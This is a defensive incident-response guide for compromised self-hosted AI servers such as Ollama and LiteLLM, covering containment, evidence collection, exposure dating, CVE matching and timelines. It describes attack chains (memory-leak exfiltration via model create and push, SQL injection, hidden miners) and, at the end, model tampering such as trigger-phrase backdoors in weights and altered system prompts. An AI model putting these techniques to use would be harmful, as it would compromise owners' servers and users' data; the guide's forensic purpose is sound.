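Many natural reactions to an intrusion, such as restarting the service, upgrading it or deleting an unfamiliar model, stop the intruder but also erase evidence. Working in the right order prevents most of that loss.

The full sequence below is for a suspected host compromise. If strangers only ran prompts, closing the access and saving the logs and the model list is usually enough. The full sequence also applies to unexplained tampering, because Rapid7, as Cornelißen reports, advises treating a server with an unexplained model as compromised.

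### The order of work

1. Block traffic in both directions from outside the machine, using a cloud network rule, a router or an isolated switch. An intruder with administrator rights can undo any rule on the machine itself. Leave one opening, for SSH from the responder's own address. Without the block, the intruder can keep stealing data and deleting traces while the responder is copying them.
2. Keep the machine running, and don't restart the service or its container. Memory holds the running programs, their connections and sometimes the only copy of a script, and all of it disappears when the power goes.
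3. Record whatever changes by the minute: open connections, running programs and their parents, logged-in users and loaded models. A disk copied later will contain files but won't show which program was connected to which address.
4. Copy the logs, then the disks, to another machine. Logs come first because they are small and the system may soon overwrite them. A full disk copy also picks up deleted files that nothing has yet overwritten. Without one, the investigator has to work on the original and alters it with every step.
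5. Only then remove anything. Deleting a model or a scheduled task too early also deletes its contents and its date, which may be the best clue to how it got there.

The block has to cover both inbound and outbound connections. If a tunnel exposed the service, strangers' requests arrive through an outbound connection that the tunnel program made, so an inbound block alone doesn't stop them. An outbound block alone is also not enough. In the LiteLLM attacks that Wiz recorded, the gateway returned the output of the attackers' commands in its reply to their own request, inside the description of a fake tool.

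The firewall rule that cuts access should drop packets silently, because rejecting them can close connections at once, while a silent drop usually leaves connections in Linux's connection table for some minutes, long enough to record. In Amazon's cloud, changing a security group may leave existing connections open. A network access control list cuts them, but it applies to every machine in the subnet. Neither stops the machine from using Amazon's DNS server, so data can still leak through DNS lookups.

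The responder should log in with a new temporary key, because an intruder may be able to capture any password typed on the machine. For the same reason, the evidence machine should fetch the copies instead of having the suspect machine send them.

Some guidance puts copying before blocking. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), lists "forensic copies before containment". That order makes sense for some of the framework's containment steps, such as resetting a model's memory and purging conversation histories, which destroy data. A block outside the machine destroys very little, and waiting for copies can take hours. At 200 MB a second, a 2 TB disk takes 2 hours and 47 minutes to copy, whereas the intruder in the Azure Kubernetes case had taken the cloud credentials within 86 seconds. A responder who is already logged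 in can save the list of connections before the block, because that takes seconds, and collect everything else after the machine is cut off.

### Copying a program whose file is gone

The compromised machine should stay on because shutting it down can destroy evidence that is no longer on disk. On Wiz's LiteLLM decoy, attackers hid a miner called `gmon` in `/tmp/.dbus-cache/`. Their script unpacked it from a downloaded archive, started it in a separate session, and then deleted the folder.

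The miner kept running because deleting a file in Linux removes its name but leaves its contents on the disk while a running program is using them. Restarting the server would have ended the miner and allowed the file's contents to be overwritten. The script as Wiz published it has nothing to start the miner again, so the server would have looked healthy to its owner while the same flaw remained open.

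While the program runs, the responder can recover its contents through `/proc`, a Linux folder of live information about each process. In this example, the suspect process is number 4821. The responder types the commands on the evidence machine and stores the results there, so nothing overwrites deleted files on the suspect disk.

```
ssh root@server 'ls -l /proc/[0-9]*/exe'            > programs.txt
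ssh root@server 'ps -eo pid,ppid,user,lstart,args'  > processes.txt
ssh root@server 'nsenter -t 4821 -n ss -tunap'      > connections.txt
ssh root@server 'cat /proc/4821/environ'            > environment.bin
ssh root@server 'cat /proc/4821/exe'                > 4821.sample
sha256sum 4821.sample
```

The first command lists the program file behind each process, and the miner's line would end in `gmon (deleted)`. The second records each process's parent and start time. The third lists the connections in the suspect process's network namespace. A container normally has its own namespace, so the usual connection list on the host would leave out a miner inside the container. The fifth copies the deleted program. The copy is identical to the original file, so the responder can compare its hash with published ones, but nobody should run it.

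The archive that contained `gmon` was not open in any running program. Its contents may survive in unused disk space, but only a full disk copy would preserve them, and solid-state drives often clear such space quickly.

A miner's settings may not be readable in its program file, because it can receive them after it starts or unpack them only in memory. The tool `gcore` saves the memory of one process, which may contain the mining pool's address and the account the money goes to. AVML, a free Microsoft tool, saves the whole machine's memory, but AI servers often have a lot of it, and sending 512 GB over a gigabit network takes more than an hour. Responders should therefore save the suspect process's memory first. Neither tool saves the graphics card's own memory, which mostly holds the model and the text it is processing.

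An intruder with administrator rights may have altered the system so that `ps` and `ls` hide the malware. The firewall's log is a useful check because the intruder doesn't control it. If the log shows connection attempts that no listed process explains, the lists are probably incomplete.

After recording the live state, the responder can run `docker pause`, which freezes every process in the container and keeps its memory. Freezing is better than killing the miner because Microsoft found malware on the LiteLLM gateway that kept restarting itself in a loop. A frozen service can't respond to requests, so the responder should request its model list before pausing the container.

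### What disappears when a container or rented machine stops

Stopping a Docker container ends its processes and empties any folder held in memory, such as `/dev/shm`. Files the intruder changed on the container's own disk layer survive until the container is removed. Routine commands such as `docker compose down` remove containers, a container started with `--rm` deletes itself when it stops, and an upgrade replaces the old container with a new one. In Kubernetes, deleting a pod (a group of containers that run together) also deletes its temporary storage.

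Automatic systems can also destroy evidence, and the network block may trigger them. A load balancer that can no longer reach the machine reports it as unhealthy, and the cloud then replaces it. A cost-saving script that shuts down idle GPU machines shuts this one down because it is receiving no requests. Before or immediately after the block, the responder should switch off automatic replacement, idle shutdown and automatic updates for the machine. On Kubernetes, changing a pod's labels detaches it from the system that manages it. Kubernetes then starts a replacement with the same flaw, so the responder has to close the public route to the service first.

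Evidence on rented GPU machines is especially easy to lose. Their fast local disks, which often hold models and temporary files, usually lose their contents when the machine stops, and snapshots from the provider's control panel cover only network disks. Container rental services commonly wipe everything outside one designated folder. The cheapest rentals let the provider take the machine back, sometimes with less than a minute's notice. On such a machine, the responder should copy the local disk before the network disk. Telling the provider about the investigation is also worthwhile, because a complaint about mining or attacks may lead it to shut the machine down.

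Keeping the machine on costs little compared with the value of the evidence. At $20 an hour, the price used earlier to estimate losses, twelve hours cost $240.

### What to collect from an AI service

A standard disk and memory copy contains most of the evidence, but the investigator then has to find it. Querying the service directly takes a few minutes and provides something readable to start with.

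| Evidence | Where to get it | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model list with dates and digests | Ollama's `/api/ps`, then `/api/tags` | `ollama list` shortens the digests and gives only rough ages |
| Model definitions and templates | `/api/show` for each model, and Ollama's `manifests` folder with its file dates | Reading a definition does not run the model |
| Service configuration | `systemctl cat ollama`, Docker Compose files, proxy settings, LiteLLM's `config.yaml` | Settings often sit in separate override files |
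| Environment | `/proc/<number>/environ` for the service's process | It contains working keys, so the copy needs encryption |
| Gateway key tables | A dump of the database, including `LiteLLM_VerificationToken`, `LiteLLM_ProxyModelTable` and `LiteLLM_SpendLogs` | Automatic deletion has to be off first |
| Container layers and mounts | `docker inspect`, `docker logs`, `docker diff`, `docker commit` | `docker commit` leaves out mounted folders |
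| Connected tools | The list of MCP servers, with each one's start command, tool descriptions and credentials | A local server's start command runs on the machine itself |
| Document stores | The database's own snapshot, its list of collections and its query log | The original files won't show passages a stranger added only to the database |

Responders query Ollama's `/api/ps` first because it lists the models in memory, and Ollama normally unloads a model after five minutes without requests. vLLM fills the `created` field in its model list with the current time, so the dates on the model files and the command line that started vLLM are better evidence.

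Responders should save the environment variables and the gateway's database in separate encrypted archives. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database with a secret that normally comes from the environment, so anyone who obtains both copies can read every key. The image that `docker commit` creates can also contain secrets, so responders should never push it to a shared registry.

CoSAI also asks for copies of the model weights, the large files of numbers that make up a model. These can run to hundreds of gigabytes, so responders should first copy the small files that name and configure each model, and leave the weights for the later disk copy. CoSAI has a stronger case for saving raw answers, because they are irreplaceable. A model generally doesn't give the same answer twice, so sending a stranger's prompt again won't reveal what the stranger received.

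For workflow tools such as Kestra, responders should also preserve the workflow definitions, the run history and the built-in key-value store, where the intruders in the case Microsoft described left the data they had collected. In the RAGFlow case, some of the command lines Microsoft recorded were cut short. A copy of the changed files can fill such gaps.

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the US standards institute's general guide, recommends recording what responders do as well as what they find. A paper logbook is acceptable. Each entry needs the time in UTC, the person, the command and the hash of any file collected. Without that record, an investigator may later mistake the responder's login for the intruder's. NIST accepts that most cases don't need the formal custody procedures used for prosecutions, but it still treats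 everything collected as evidence, so only authorised people should have access. Analysis can start once the copies are safe.

### Cutting off at once or watching longer

Some responders prefer to leave an intruder connected for a while and watch, because this can reveal other servers the intruder has access to. An intruder who is cut off from one server will know that someone is looking and may still have access to others. NIST warns that a superficial search for other affected machines can let an incident continue indefinitely on systems nobody is monitoring.

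Watching an intruder before cutting off access lets the attack continue. NIST calls this delay potentially dangerous because the attacker could gain more access or break into other systems. It advises consulting the legal department before diverting an attacker into a monitored environment. On an exposed AI service, the danger may go well beyond mining. Wiz notes that outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks using the same two flaws that probably gave intruders access in Microsoft's LiteLLM case. If the intruder is using the service to attack someone else, each hour of watching also puts that target at risk.

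A small team should cut off access at once. Watching the intruder first makes sense only if there is good reason to suspect that several machines are compromised, experienced people are available day and night, limits on outbound traffic already prevent serious theft, and a named manager has agreed to a time limit. Even then, the team should prepare to cut off all the machines at the same time, because disconnecting them one by one gives the intruder a chance to move to the others.

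The outside firewall block also provides some of the information that watching the attacker would. Malware still running behind the block keeps trying to reach its control server, and the firewall logs each address it tries. Ten or fifteen minutes of logging can produce a list of addresses to search for in every other machine's records. The responder should therefore let the log build up before pausing the container, unless the malware is destroying files.

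### Revoking stolen keys before the copying is finished

Blocking the machine does not stop an intruder from using a provider key they have already copied. In the case Google and Mandiant investigated, the bill grew by about $2,000 a minute, so waiting nearly three hours for a disk copy to finish before cutting access would have cost over $300,000.

The owner should revoke a provider key immediately if any of these is true:

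- the provider's usage report shows calls that the owner's gateway did not make
- process events show that a program read the service's environment and then connected to an unfamiliar address
- the intruder has altered the code that handles keys, as in the RAGFlow case
- the key has no spending cap and the intruder could have read it

Revoking a provider key rarely harms the evidence, because it happens in the provider account and changes nothing on the suspect machine. The owner should first save the key's usage report, which takes a minute or two, and then disable the key instead of deleting it if the provider allows that. Cornelißen recommends making such changes from a clean device. The main drawback is that every application using the key stops working, but many will have stopped already because the gateway is cut off.

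Revoking the keys that the gateway itself issues to staff and applications can wait until the database has been copied. These keys work only through the gateway, so a thief can't use them once the network block is in place, and revoking them sooner would alter the database before it is copied. Revocation can't wait if a second gateway that shares the database is still online, because it would accept the same keys.

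An intruder who has copied the machine's temporary cloud credentials can keep using them from elsewhere until they expire, even if the machine is isolated, so the owner should also revoke the active sessions of the machine's cloud role. Someone working alone should isolate the machine, deal with any key that meets the conditions above, and then start collecting evidence. The owner should replace all other credentials during the rebuild.

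### What the published guides add

None of the four best-known guides gives a step-by-step order for responding to a hijacked model server, but each helps with part of the job. The third revision of NIST's general guide, Special Publication 800-61 (April 2025), covers decisions such as how to set priorities, when to watch and what to record, and leaves technical procedures to other documents. It was still current in November 2026, when NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed an update as future work. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", and the work covers attacks on such systems as well as harm from their misuse or malfunction. At the workshop in May, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, was still asking which example incidents would justify new guidance.

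The AI playbook led by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sets out how companies can voluntarily report AI-related incidents, what protections apply to the information they share and what the agency does with it (CISA, 2025). According to ExecutiveGov, its checklist covers a description of the incident, how the organisation detected it, and which AI systems and users it affected. A responder who writes these down in the first hours will have most of a report ready.

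CoSAI's framework is the most useful of the four for deciding what to copy, because it covers plain models, models with memory, retrieval systems and agents separately. Version 1.0 came out in November 2025, and Hengesbaugh (2026) was still recommending it that October in *Thought for the week*. The framework advises making copies first, which is important to do before following its advice to purge anything.

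OWASP, a non-profit known for its work on web security, wrote the *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) for security staff without deep knowledge of AI. The guide has separate guidance for attacks on AI systems, on their supply chains and on outside model providers. The guidance on providers helps an owner whose own server is clean but whose provider has been breached.

Newer sources put more weight on preparation. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, argues that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before it goes into use, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. AWS (2026) reports that its customers improvise containment during incidents, and that killing an agent mid-task corrupts the systems that depend on it. A small team's plan can fit on one page: who may disconnect the server, the exact firewall change,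 which automatic restarts to switch off, where to store copies of the evidence, and how to reach each provider's key settings from another computer. The team should test the firewall change once on a quiet day, checking that the service is unreachable from outside while the responder can still log in.

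## Finding out whether a server was compromised before it was secured

Closing the port keeps strangers out, but the owner still needs to find out what earlier visitors did. An investigator determines when the server was exposed, lists the software versions that ran during that period, searches for traces of the visitors' activity and arranges the findings in one timeline. The investigator should work from the copies made during containment.

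### Dating the exposure

The *exposure window* runs from when strangers could first reach the service to when access was closed. Records rarely show exactly when it began. If they show that the server was private on 1 March and open on 18 March, the investigator should search from 1 March but report exposure as confirmed only from 18 March.

Strangers can reach a server only if it accepts outside connections and no firewall blocks them, so the window starts on the later of those two dates. Ollama's log helps with the first. Each time the program starts, it writes a line with its listening address and version, and this command finds those lines in a copied Linux journal:

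```
journalctl -D evidence/journal -u ollama --utc -o short-iso | grep "Listening on"
```

The address `127.0.0.1:11434` means the server was private, unless a proxy or tunnel forwarded requests to it. The address `[::]:11434` means Ollama was listening on all of the machine's addresses. If the journal doesn't go back far enough, the modification date of the settings file that contains `OLLAMA_HOST` can be used instead, though it shows only the latest edit. For a container, `docker inspect` gives the creation date and the published ports. Old backups and settings kept in version control such as Git are better evidence, because they show the earlier settings.

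The cloud audit log records changes to the firewall. In Amazon's cloud, the event `AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress` means someone added a rule letting traffic in, and `RevokeSecurityGroupIngress` means someone removed one. The investigator also needs the date the machine received its public address, since an open rule doesn't expose the machine to the internet without one. If the owner used a proxy with HTTPS, public certificate logs show when someone obtained a certificate for the server's name, often within a day of the server going online.

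Companies that scan the internet keep records that an intruder on the server cannot edit. SentinelLABS and Censys built their survey from 7.23 million observations, each showing that an address answered on a particular date. Scanners may also save the server's responses. Censys' *Ollama Drama* analyses the sizes of models running on open servers, and Malware Patrol collected version numbers from a sample of 4,400 servers, of which only about 7% ran the latest stable release. A scan archive can therefore supply a version number, and sometimes a list of models, from months before the owner's logs begin.

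A missing entry in a scan archive doesn't show that the server was closed, because scanners' coverage differs widely. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) appeared in February, less than three months before another company put the number of exposed instances at about 300,000. Checking several archives is therefore worthwhile. An entry can also describe someone else's server, because cloud and home addresses pass from one customer to another. If the models in the entry match the owner's, it is probably the right server.

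### Matching versions to flaws

The investigator next lists every version that ran during the window, with its dates. Ollama's start-up log lines show both. LiteLLM's installed package folder has the version in its name, and the folder's date is usually the installation date. A Docker tag such as `latest` points to different versions over time, so the image digest identifies the version more reliably.

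| Software and version | Flaw | Trace to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama before 0.1.34 | Probllama: a malicious download reaches files outside the model folder | Model names with encoded file paths, unfamiliar system files |
| Ollama before 0.17.1 | CVE-2026-7482: strangers read the server's memory | A model creation followed by an upload to an unknown address |
| LiteLLM 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 | CVE-2026-42208: strangers read and change the database | Database errors, unknown keys, missing usage rows |
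| LiteLLM 1.74.2 to 1.83.6 | CVE-2026-42271: the MCP test feature runs commands | The gateway starting a shell or Python |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Malicious code in the release itself | A foreign `.pth` file, unexplained outbound connections |

The ranges overlap, so a gateway that ran LiteLLM 1.82.7 in the spring had the malicious code and both flaws. Finding evidence of one attack doesn't rule out the others.

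The security firm Cyera found the Ollama memory leak and named it Bleeding Llama. The flaw is in Ollama's loader for GGUF model files. A malformed file makes Ollama read past the end of the file's data into neighbouring memory and copy what it reads into a new model. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) rates the flaw 9.1 out of 10 and estimates that about 300,000 servers were reachable from the internet. Cyera reports that the leaked memory held users' prompts, system prompts and environment variables, so any provider key in Ollama's environment was at risk.

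The attack needs only three requests and no password, but even Ollama's default log can show the pattern. *Ollama’s GGUF Quantizer Bleeds Heap*, from trackr.live, describes how the attacker uploads a file to `/api/blobs`, calls `/api/create` and then uses `/api/push` to send the new model to a machine of their choice. A server that only answers prompts does not need to send models anywhere, so the `/api/push` request is the strongest sign. The firewall's outbound log should also show the transfer, and its size helps distinguish leaked memory from the theft of a whole model, which usually takes up gigabytes.

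The investigator should search the whole period in which a vulnerable version was reachable, not just the time since the flaw was disclosed. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) dates the fix to 25 February, when Ollama released version 0.17.1, but Cyera did not publish its findings until 5 May. During those 69 days, an owner who upgraded only in response to security news had no obvious reason to hurry, while anyone who studied the changes in Ollama's public code could have worked out the flaw. Wiz warns that attackers do this with open-source AI software.

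Owners of Windows machines have more to check. On 10 May, NewMaxx warned that Ollama's automatic updater for Windows also had a serious flaw that was still unfixed.

CVE-2026-42208, the LiteLLM database flaw, is an *SQL injection*. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the maintainers as explaining that LiteLLM pasted a caller's key into the text of a database query when checking it. A stranger without a valid key could therefore put database commands where the key belonged. Particle.news' *Hackers Exploit Critical LiteLLM SQL Injection Within 36 Hours of Advisory* gives 1.83.7 as the first fixed version.

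The 36 hours in that headline run from 24 April 2026, when the advisory appeared in a public index. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* dates the maintainers' advisory to 20 April, so an investigator who searches only from the 24th may start too late. SecurityWeek and Particle.news both rely on Sysdig, which saw the attacks, but SecurityWeek reports that attackers accessed tables with sensitive information, while Particle.news reports a targeted probe of the database's structure and no confirmed breach. The queries were precise enough to show that the attackers knew which tables hold keys and settings. Owners still have to check their own records to find out whether the same thing happened to them.

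Finding out whether a server was compromised is harder than usual here because the flaw also put the audit records at risk. LiteLLM keeps its usage table in the same database, and SC Media reports that an attacker could modify the data as well as read it, so an intruder could have deleted the rows that showed their own calls. The investigator should compare the usage table with records stored elsewhere, such as the proxy's access log and the provider's bill. If the proxy logged 4,120 successful model calls on 27 April and the table has 3,870 rows for that day, the 250 missing rows could be the result of failed database writes or deletion.

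The proxy's log normally omits the header that carried the attack. The log from PostgreSQL, the database LiteLLM uses, is more useful because by default it records any query that causes an error, and an attacker probing a database tends to cause several errors. The investigator should also look for keys, users and models that no administrator added. Upgrading to 1.83.7 would not have removed an administrator's key that an intruder created in April.

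A server running a vulnerable version could have been attacked, but so could one running a safe version, which is protected only against the flaws that version fixes. The attack tool that Sysdig watched on an open Ollama server in June used no software flaw, because the server answered anyone who connected. Settings also affect whether a server was vulnerable. SC Media reports that LiteLLM's maintainers offered a temporary setting for teams that couldn't upgrade at once, so a gateway with an old version number may have been safe from the day somebody applied that setting.

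### Which traces survive

Months after a visit, much of the evidence described earlier will be gone. The investigator can save time by working out what could remain.

| Trace | What usually destroys it |
|---|---|
| Running programs, open connections, files in `/dev/shm` | A restart |
| Changed files inside a container | Replacing the container |
| Request logs | The log's size or age limit |
| Unknown models | Deletion by the visitor or the owner |
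| SSH keys and scheduled tasks | Deliberate removal or a rebuild |
| Provider usage reports and scan archives | The outside company's own time limit |

A search of the disk may find little evidence of a compromise. The installer for the miner that Akamai analysed, `i.sh`, saved the program in memory at `/dev/shm/.sys-update`, started it and wiped the file. After a restart, the best remaining evidence would be the record of the download in the outbound log.

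Searching old request logs again can turn up evidence missed at the time, because researchers have since published what to look for. Besides the question about US states, GreyNoise lists one about how often the letter "r" appears in a word. It also names three networks prominent in the attack traffic (AS152194, AS210558 and AS51396). An owner without stored prompts can still look up which network each caller belonged to. Sysdig's tool printed the made-up words `VAPTb3gin` and `VAPTfin` before and after each test of whether it had broken into a target. Finding either word in stored prompts means someone probably used the model to attack others, while finding one in the machine's own process events means the machine was probably a target.

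Censys sent two prompts to each of about 10,600 open Ollama servers for research, so a couple of odd prompts from a known scanner's address are weak evidence of abuse.

### What Rapid7 found on open servers

Rapid7's scan of 10 November 2026 is the best measure so far of how often strangers leave traces on open Ollama servers. The firm requested each server's list of models and examined the names. Cornelißen reports that on 4,209 of 7,675 servers (54.8%), at least one name suggested that a stranger had accessed the server. The table shows the main groups.

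| Names in the model list | Servers | Share | What they show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers such as `zzvitals-beacon` or `verif_sys`, some containing the server's own IP address | 3,091 | 40.3% | Someone tested whether the server accepts changes, and may have been keeping an inventory |
| Models from a bare IP address and port | 1,817 | 23.7% | Someone told the server to contact a machine they chose |
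| Models from free tunnels or throwaway registries such as `ttl.sh` | 1,721 | 22.4% | The same, through an address that is hard to trace |
| `gpt-4o`, `gpt-4` and `claude-3-opus` together | 1,190 | 15.5% | Someone probably gave small models the names of expensive ones |
| Encoded paths to system files | 55 | 0.7% | Someone tried to reach files outside the model folder |

The groups add up to 7,874, nearly twice the number of affected servers, which means many servers had traces of more than one kind. One visitor may have left several kinds, or several visitors may have found the same server. Either way, it is worth looking for other traces after explaining one strange name.

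The markers are the most common trace and the least harmful in themselves, but a stranger who can create one can also create, replace or delete other models. Some of the markers Rapid7 found dated from June and were still there in November, so the servers' owners had either not noticed them or not known what they were. An investigator can also use a marker's age to decide how far back to look, which may be further than the request log goes.

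A foreign address in a model's name is more serious. The download may have only tested whether the server would call back, but it can also be the attack. Rogue Authority describes malware that has posed as a model registry since mid-November and served fake models to Ollama servers. The file names inside these models point outside the model folder, so a mining library ends up elsewhere on the machine. Ollama also uses a model's name to decide where to upload it, so the same kind of entry could be left over from an upload, including one that carried leaked memory. In the log, downloads appear as requests to `/api/pull` and uploads as requests to `/api/push`.

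The renamed models look more like the work of a single tool than of individual owners, because the same three famous names, from two competing companies, appear on 1,190 servers. Renaming also has a plausible innocent explanation, and a single alias would be unremarkable. Some applications request only OpenAI's model names, and an owner can make them work with Ollama by copying a local model under the expected name.

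The 55 servers with encoded paths have attracted the most alarm, and the evidence from them is the easiest to overstate. The paths led to password files, environment variables and Amazon cloud settings, and on ten servers to Ollama's private key, which identifies the server to Ollama's cloud service. They resemble attempts to exploit Probllama. But Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* reports that Rapid7 only read what the servers published, and did not establish which versions they ran, whether the attempts worked or whether anyone took data. A path in a name proves that somebody requested the file. To find out whether they got it, the owner needs the outbound log and the version of Ollama the server was running at the time.

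Rapid7 found that about 79% of the open servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If a server was signed in, strangers could use those models at the owner's expense. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it could not tell how many servers were signed in, and it found no proven case of such abuse.

The 54.8% figure has two other weaknesses. Some of the 7,675 servers may have been decoys, and Rapid7 itself warns that counts of exposed servers should exclude likely ones. This probably changes little, since the share among real servers would still be 51.7% if 500 were decoys and all of them had traces. The figure also overstates the risk for a server that was open only briefly, which matters more to an individual owner. A scan on a single day is much more likely to find a server that stays open for a year than one open for an afternoon, and the long-lived server has had more time to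 collect traces.

### Why a clean model list proves little

The absence of strange names in the model list doesn't prove that nobody touched the server, because anyone who can add a model can also delete it, as some visitors to the Danish decoys did. Running prompts or changing an existing model also leaves no new name. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes how an attacker could plant lasting instructions in a model. Finding them requires inspecting the model itself.

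An invented example shows how weak the evidence can be. Suppose strangers had tampered with 80% of open servers, and that the 54.8% with visible traces were all among them. Out of 1,000 servers:

```
Tampered with, traces visible      548
Tampered with, list looks clean    800 - 548 = 252
Never tampered with                200
All clean-looking lists            252 + 200 = 452

Tampered with, among the clean-looking:  252 / 452 = 56%
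```

Under these assumptions, a clean list lowers the chance of tampering from 80% to 56%, which is still too high to close the investigation.

Nobody knows what share of servers strangers have tampered with, and the result depends heavily on it. If it were 60%, about 12% of the clean-looking servers would have been tampered with, compared with 78% if it were 90%. The calculation also assumes that Rapid7 read every suspicious name correctly.

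An owner can improve on the average estimate by starting from what is known about the particular server. In the example, tampering left a visible trace in 548 of 800 cases (68.5%). If a server was open for only an hour and the owner puts the chance of tampering at 10% before looking, a clean list reduces it to about 3%. A clean list provides almost no reassurance about a server that was open all year.

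### Building the timeline

A timeline lists every dated fact in one table, in UTC, with the record it came from. In this invented case, an owner closed an Ollama server on 9 June and began investigating the next day.

```
Date (UTC)     Event                                        Record
18 Mar 10:05   OLLAMA_HOST set to 0.0.0.0                   Settings in Git
18 Mar 10:12   Firewall rule opens port 11434 to everyone   Cloud audit log
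21 Mar         Server answers; version 0.16.1, 3 models     Scan archive
14 Apr 00:00   Oldest surviving request                     Ollama log
 2 May 03:40   Model "verif_sys" appears                    Model list
11 May 22:05   Blob upload, create and push in 9 seconds    Ollama log
11 May 22:05   4 MB sent to an unfamiliar address           Outbound log
20 May 09:00   Ollama upgraded to a fixed version           Ollama log
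 9 Jun 16:40   Firewall rule removed                        Cloud audit log
```

The server was exposed from 10:12 on 18 March to 16:40 on 9 June, 83 days in total. If the owner had waited another week, the cloud audit log would have deleted the record of the exact start time under its default retention period. The server ran a version with the memory leak for the first 63 days.

The request log covers only 56 of the 83 days. The scan archive fills a little of the gap. It shows the usual three models on 21 March, but not who used them. The evidence is much better from 14 April. The events of 11 May match the pattern of the memory leak. The 4 MB is far too small to be any of the server's models, but nobody has seen what it contained.

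The investigator should add facts to the table that count against the suspected story as well as those that support it. For example, if a colleague tested uploads to a new internal registry on 11 May, the table should include that test. Finding out who owns the unfamiliar address would then show which explanation is right. Gaps in the records should also have their own rows, since readers will otherwise assume that nothing happened during those periods.

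File dates are not fully reliable, because a visitor with administrator rights can change them, and copying or restoring a model can give it a new date. An entry is more reliable when records on two different machines match, as the Ollama log and the outbound log do here.

### Whether to assume the worst

In its report on 90 days of attacks, Wiz advises owners to treat a server left "unauthenticated on the internet" as "compromised", because attackers target exposed servers quickly.

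There is good evidence that attackers find exposed servers quickly. Lenhard's decoys received their first malicious request within five hours, and GreyNoise warns owners of exposed AI services that they are probably already on someone's list of targets. The rule also makes sense because owners who left a server open without a password often didn't record process events either, and without those records an investigation may take days and still be inconclusive. Missing an intruder can also cost far more than a rebuild. In one case that Google and Mandiant investigated, the bill was nearly $1 million.

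But the speed at which strangers arrive doesn't show that they broke in, and most visitors to Lenhard's decoys only probed them. Wiz sells products that find and monitor exposed AI services, so it benefits when owners treat exposure as an emergency. Wiz's decoys show what attackers do after they break in, but they don't measure how many exposed servers have been compromised.

The word "compromised" also covers different kinds of events. Someone who sent a riddle to a bare model server and someone who copied all forty keys from a gateway both had unauthorised access, but only the second intrusion is a reason to replace the keys. An owner who assumes the worst in both cases and rebuilds immediately may never investigate, and so never learn whether the intruder reached a second machine or used the first to attack someone else.

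The narrower response doesn't always take less work. Suppose a bare Ollama server takes three hours to rebuild from a clean image, and a proper investigation takes two days. Following Wiz's rule is then faster, and the owner can keep a copy of the disk in case questions arise later. On a gateway, replacing 40 keys at half an hour each takes 20 hours, and every application that uses one may stop for a while. Owners are much keener to avoid that work, but a gateway is also where a missed intruder can do the most damage.

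A short exposure is the best argument for doing less. If model-management calls arrive at random about once a day, as on most of the Danish decoys, a server has about a 4% chance of receiving one in an hour and over a 99% chance in a week. At eight a day, the average for tampering in Lenhard's data, the chance in the first hour is 28%. The real figures for a new server are probably lower, because strangers have to find it first and their requests tend to come in bursts.

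A narrower response is defensible if all of these are true:

- the server was open for less than a day
- a request log stored on another machine covers the whole window and shows no successful management or admin call from outside
- the version had no known flaw that a stranger could use
- the service could not reach provider keys, cloud credentials or private documents

The owner can then close the access, upgrade, compare the models with a saved list and watch the server closely for a few weeks. If any of the four is false or unknown, Wiz's rule is the better default. Following it does not show that the server was compromised, so an owner who rebuilds as a precaution should not report that an intruder compromised the server, particularly since that statement may have legal consequences.

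### Four verdicts

An investigation should end in a written conclusion. Four verdicts cover the possible outcomes, and each leads to a different action.

| Verdict | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | At least one reliable record has no reasonable innocent explanation | Replace every credential the intruder could reach, rebuild, and check connected systems |
| Probable | Several traces fit an intrusion, but none settles it | Take the same protective steps, and keep investigating for a fixed time |
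| No evidence, with good records | Records cover the whole window, would have shown an intrusion, and do not | Close the access, upgrade, and keep the records and the reasoning |
| Cannot be known | Records are missing for some of the window, or an intruder could have changed them | Decide by what the service could reach; if that includes keys or private data, act as for a probable intrusion |

The third verdict needs the most care because it is the one most owners hope for. "Good records" means records that would have shown the event in question. A complete request log can support the verdict for unauthorised use, but not for host compromise, since it doesn't show which programs ran. Before choosing this verdict, the investigator should name the record that would have revealed an intruder and check that it was being kept throughout the window. If it contains a test request or a known login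 from that period, logging was probably working.

A server needs a separate verdict for each level of abuse. In the timeline above, tampering is confirmed if nobody on the staff made `verif_sys`. Memory theft is probable. If the owner kept no process events, they cannot know whether the host was compromised, or anything about unauthorised use before 14 April. The owner should therefore replace every secret in Ollama's environment and rebuild the machine, even though only one of the four findings is certain.

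When a gateway is confirmed to have been compromised, eSecurity Planet recommends reviewing every credential, MCP connection and downstream service that the gateway could reach. If a database password was stolen, for example, that means searching the database's own log.

The report should state how sure the investigator is and what would change the verdict. "We found no sign of intrusion" can mean that complete records showed nothing or that there were no records to check. A more useful finding would read, "Data was probably stolen from the server's memory on 11 May. We have high confidence in this finding, which is based on two independent logs. We would withdraw it if the receiving address proved to be ours."

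A verdict can also go out of date. An owner who investigated a server in March 2026 and found nothing could not have known to look for the memory leak that Cyera disclosed in May. The owner should keep the copied records after closing the case and search them again when researchers publish a flaw in a version that ran while the server was exposed.

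## Checking whether models and their settings were altered

Closing the port does not undo a change that a stranger made to a model, and the change can affect every answer until somebody finds it. The investigator therefore has to compare each model on the server, including its weights and settings, with a trusted copy.

### What a served model consists of

Ollama assembles a served model from several parts, most of which Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* describes.

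| Part | What it does | A change that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model uses to calculate each next piece of text | The model misbehaves only when a secret phrase appears |
| Chat template | Turns a conversation into the single text the model reads | An extra line adds an instruction to every request |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | A new sentence tells it not to mention security problems |
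| Preset messages | Put a made-up conversation before the real one | False examples steer the model towards wrong answers |
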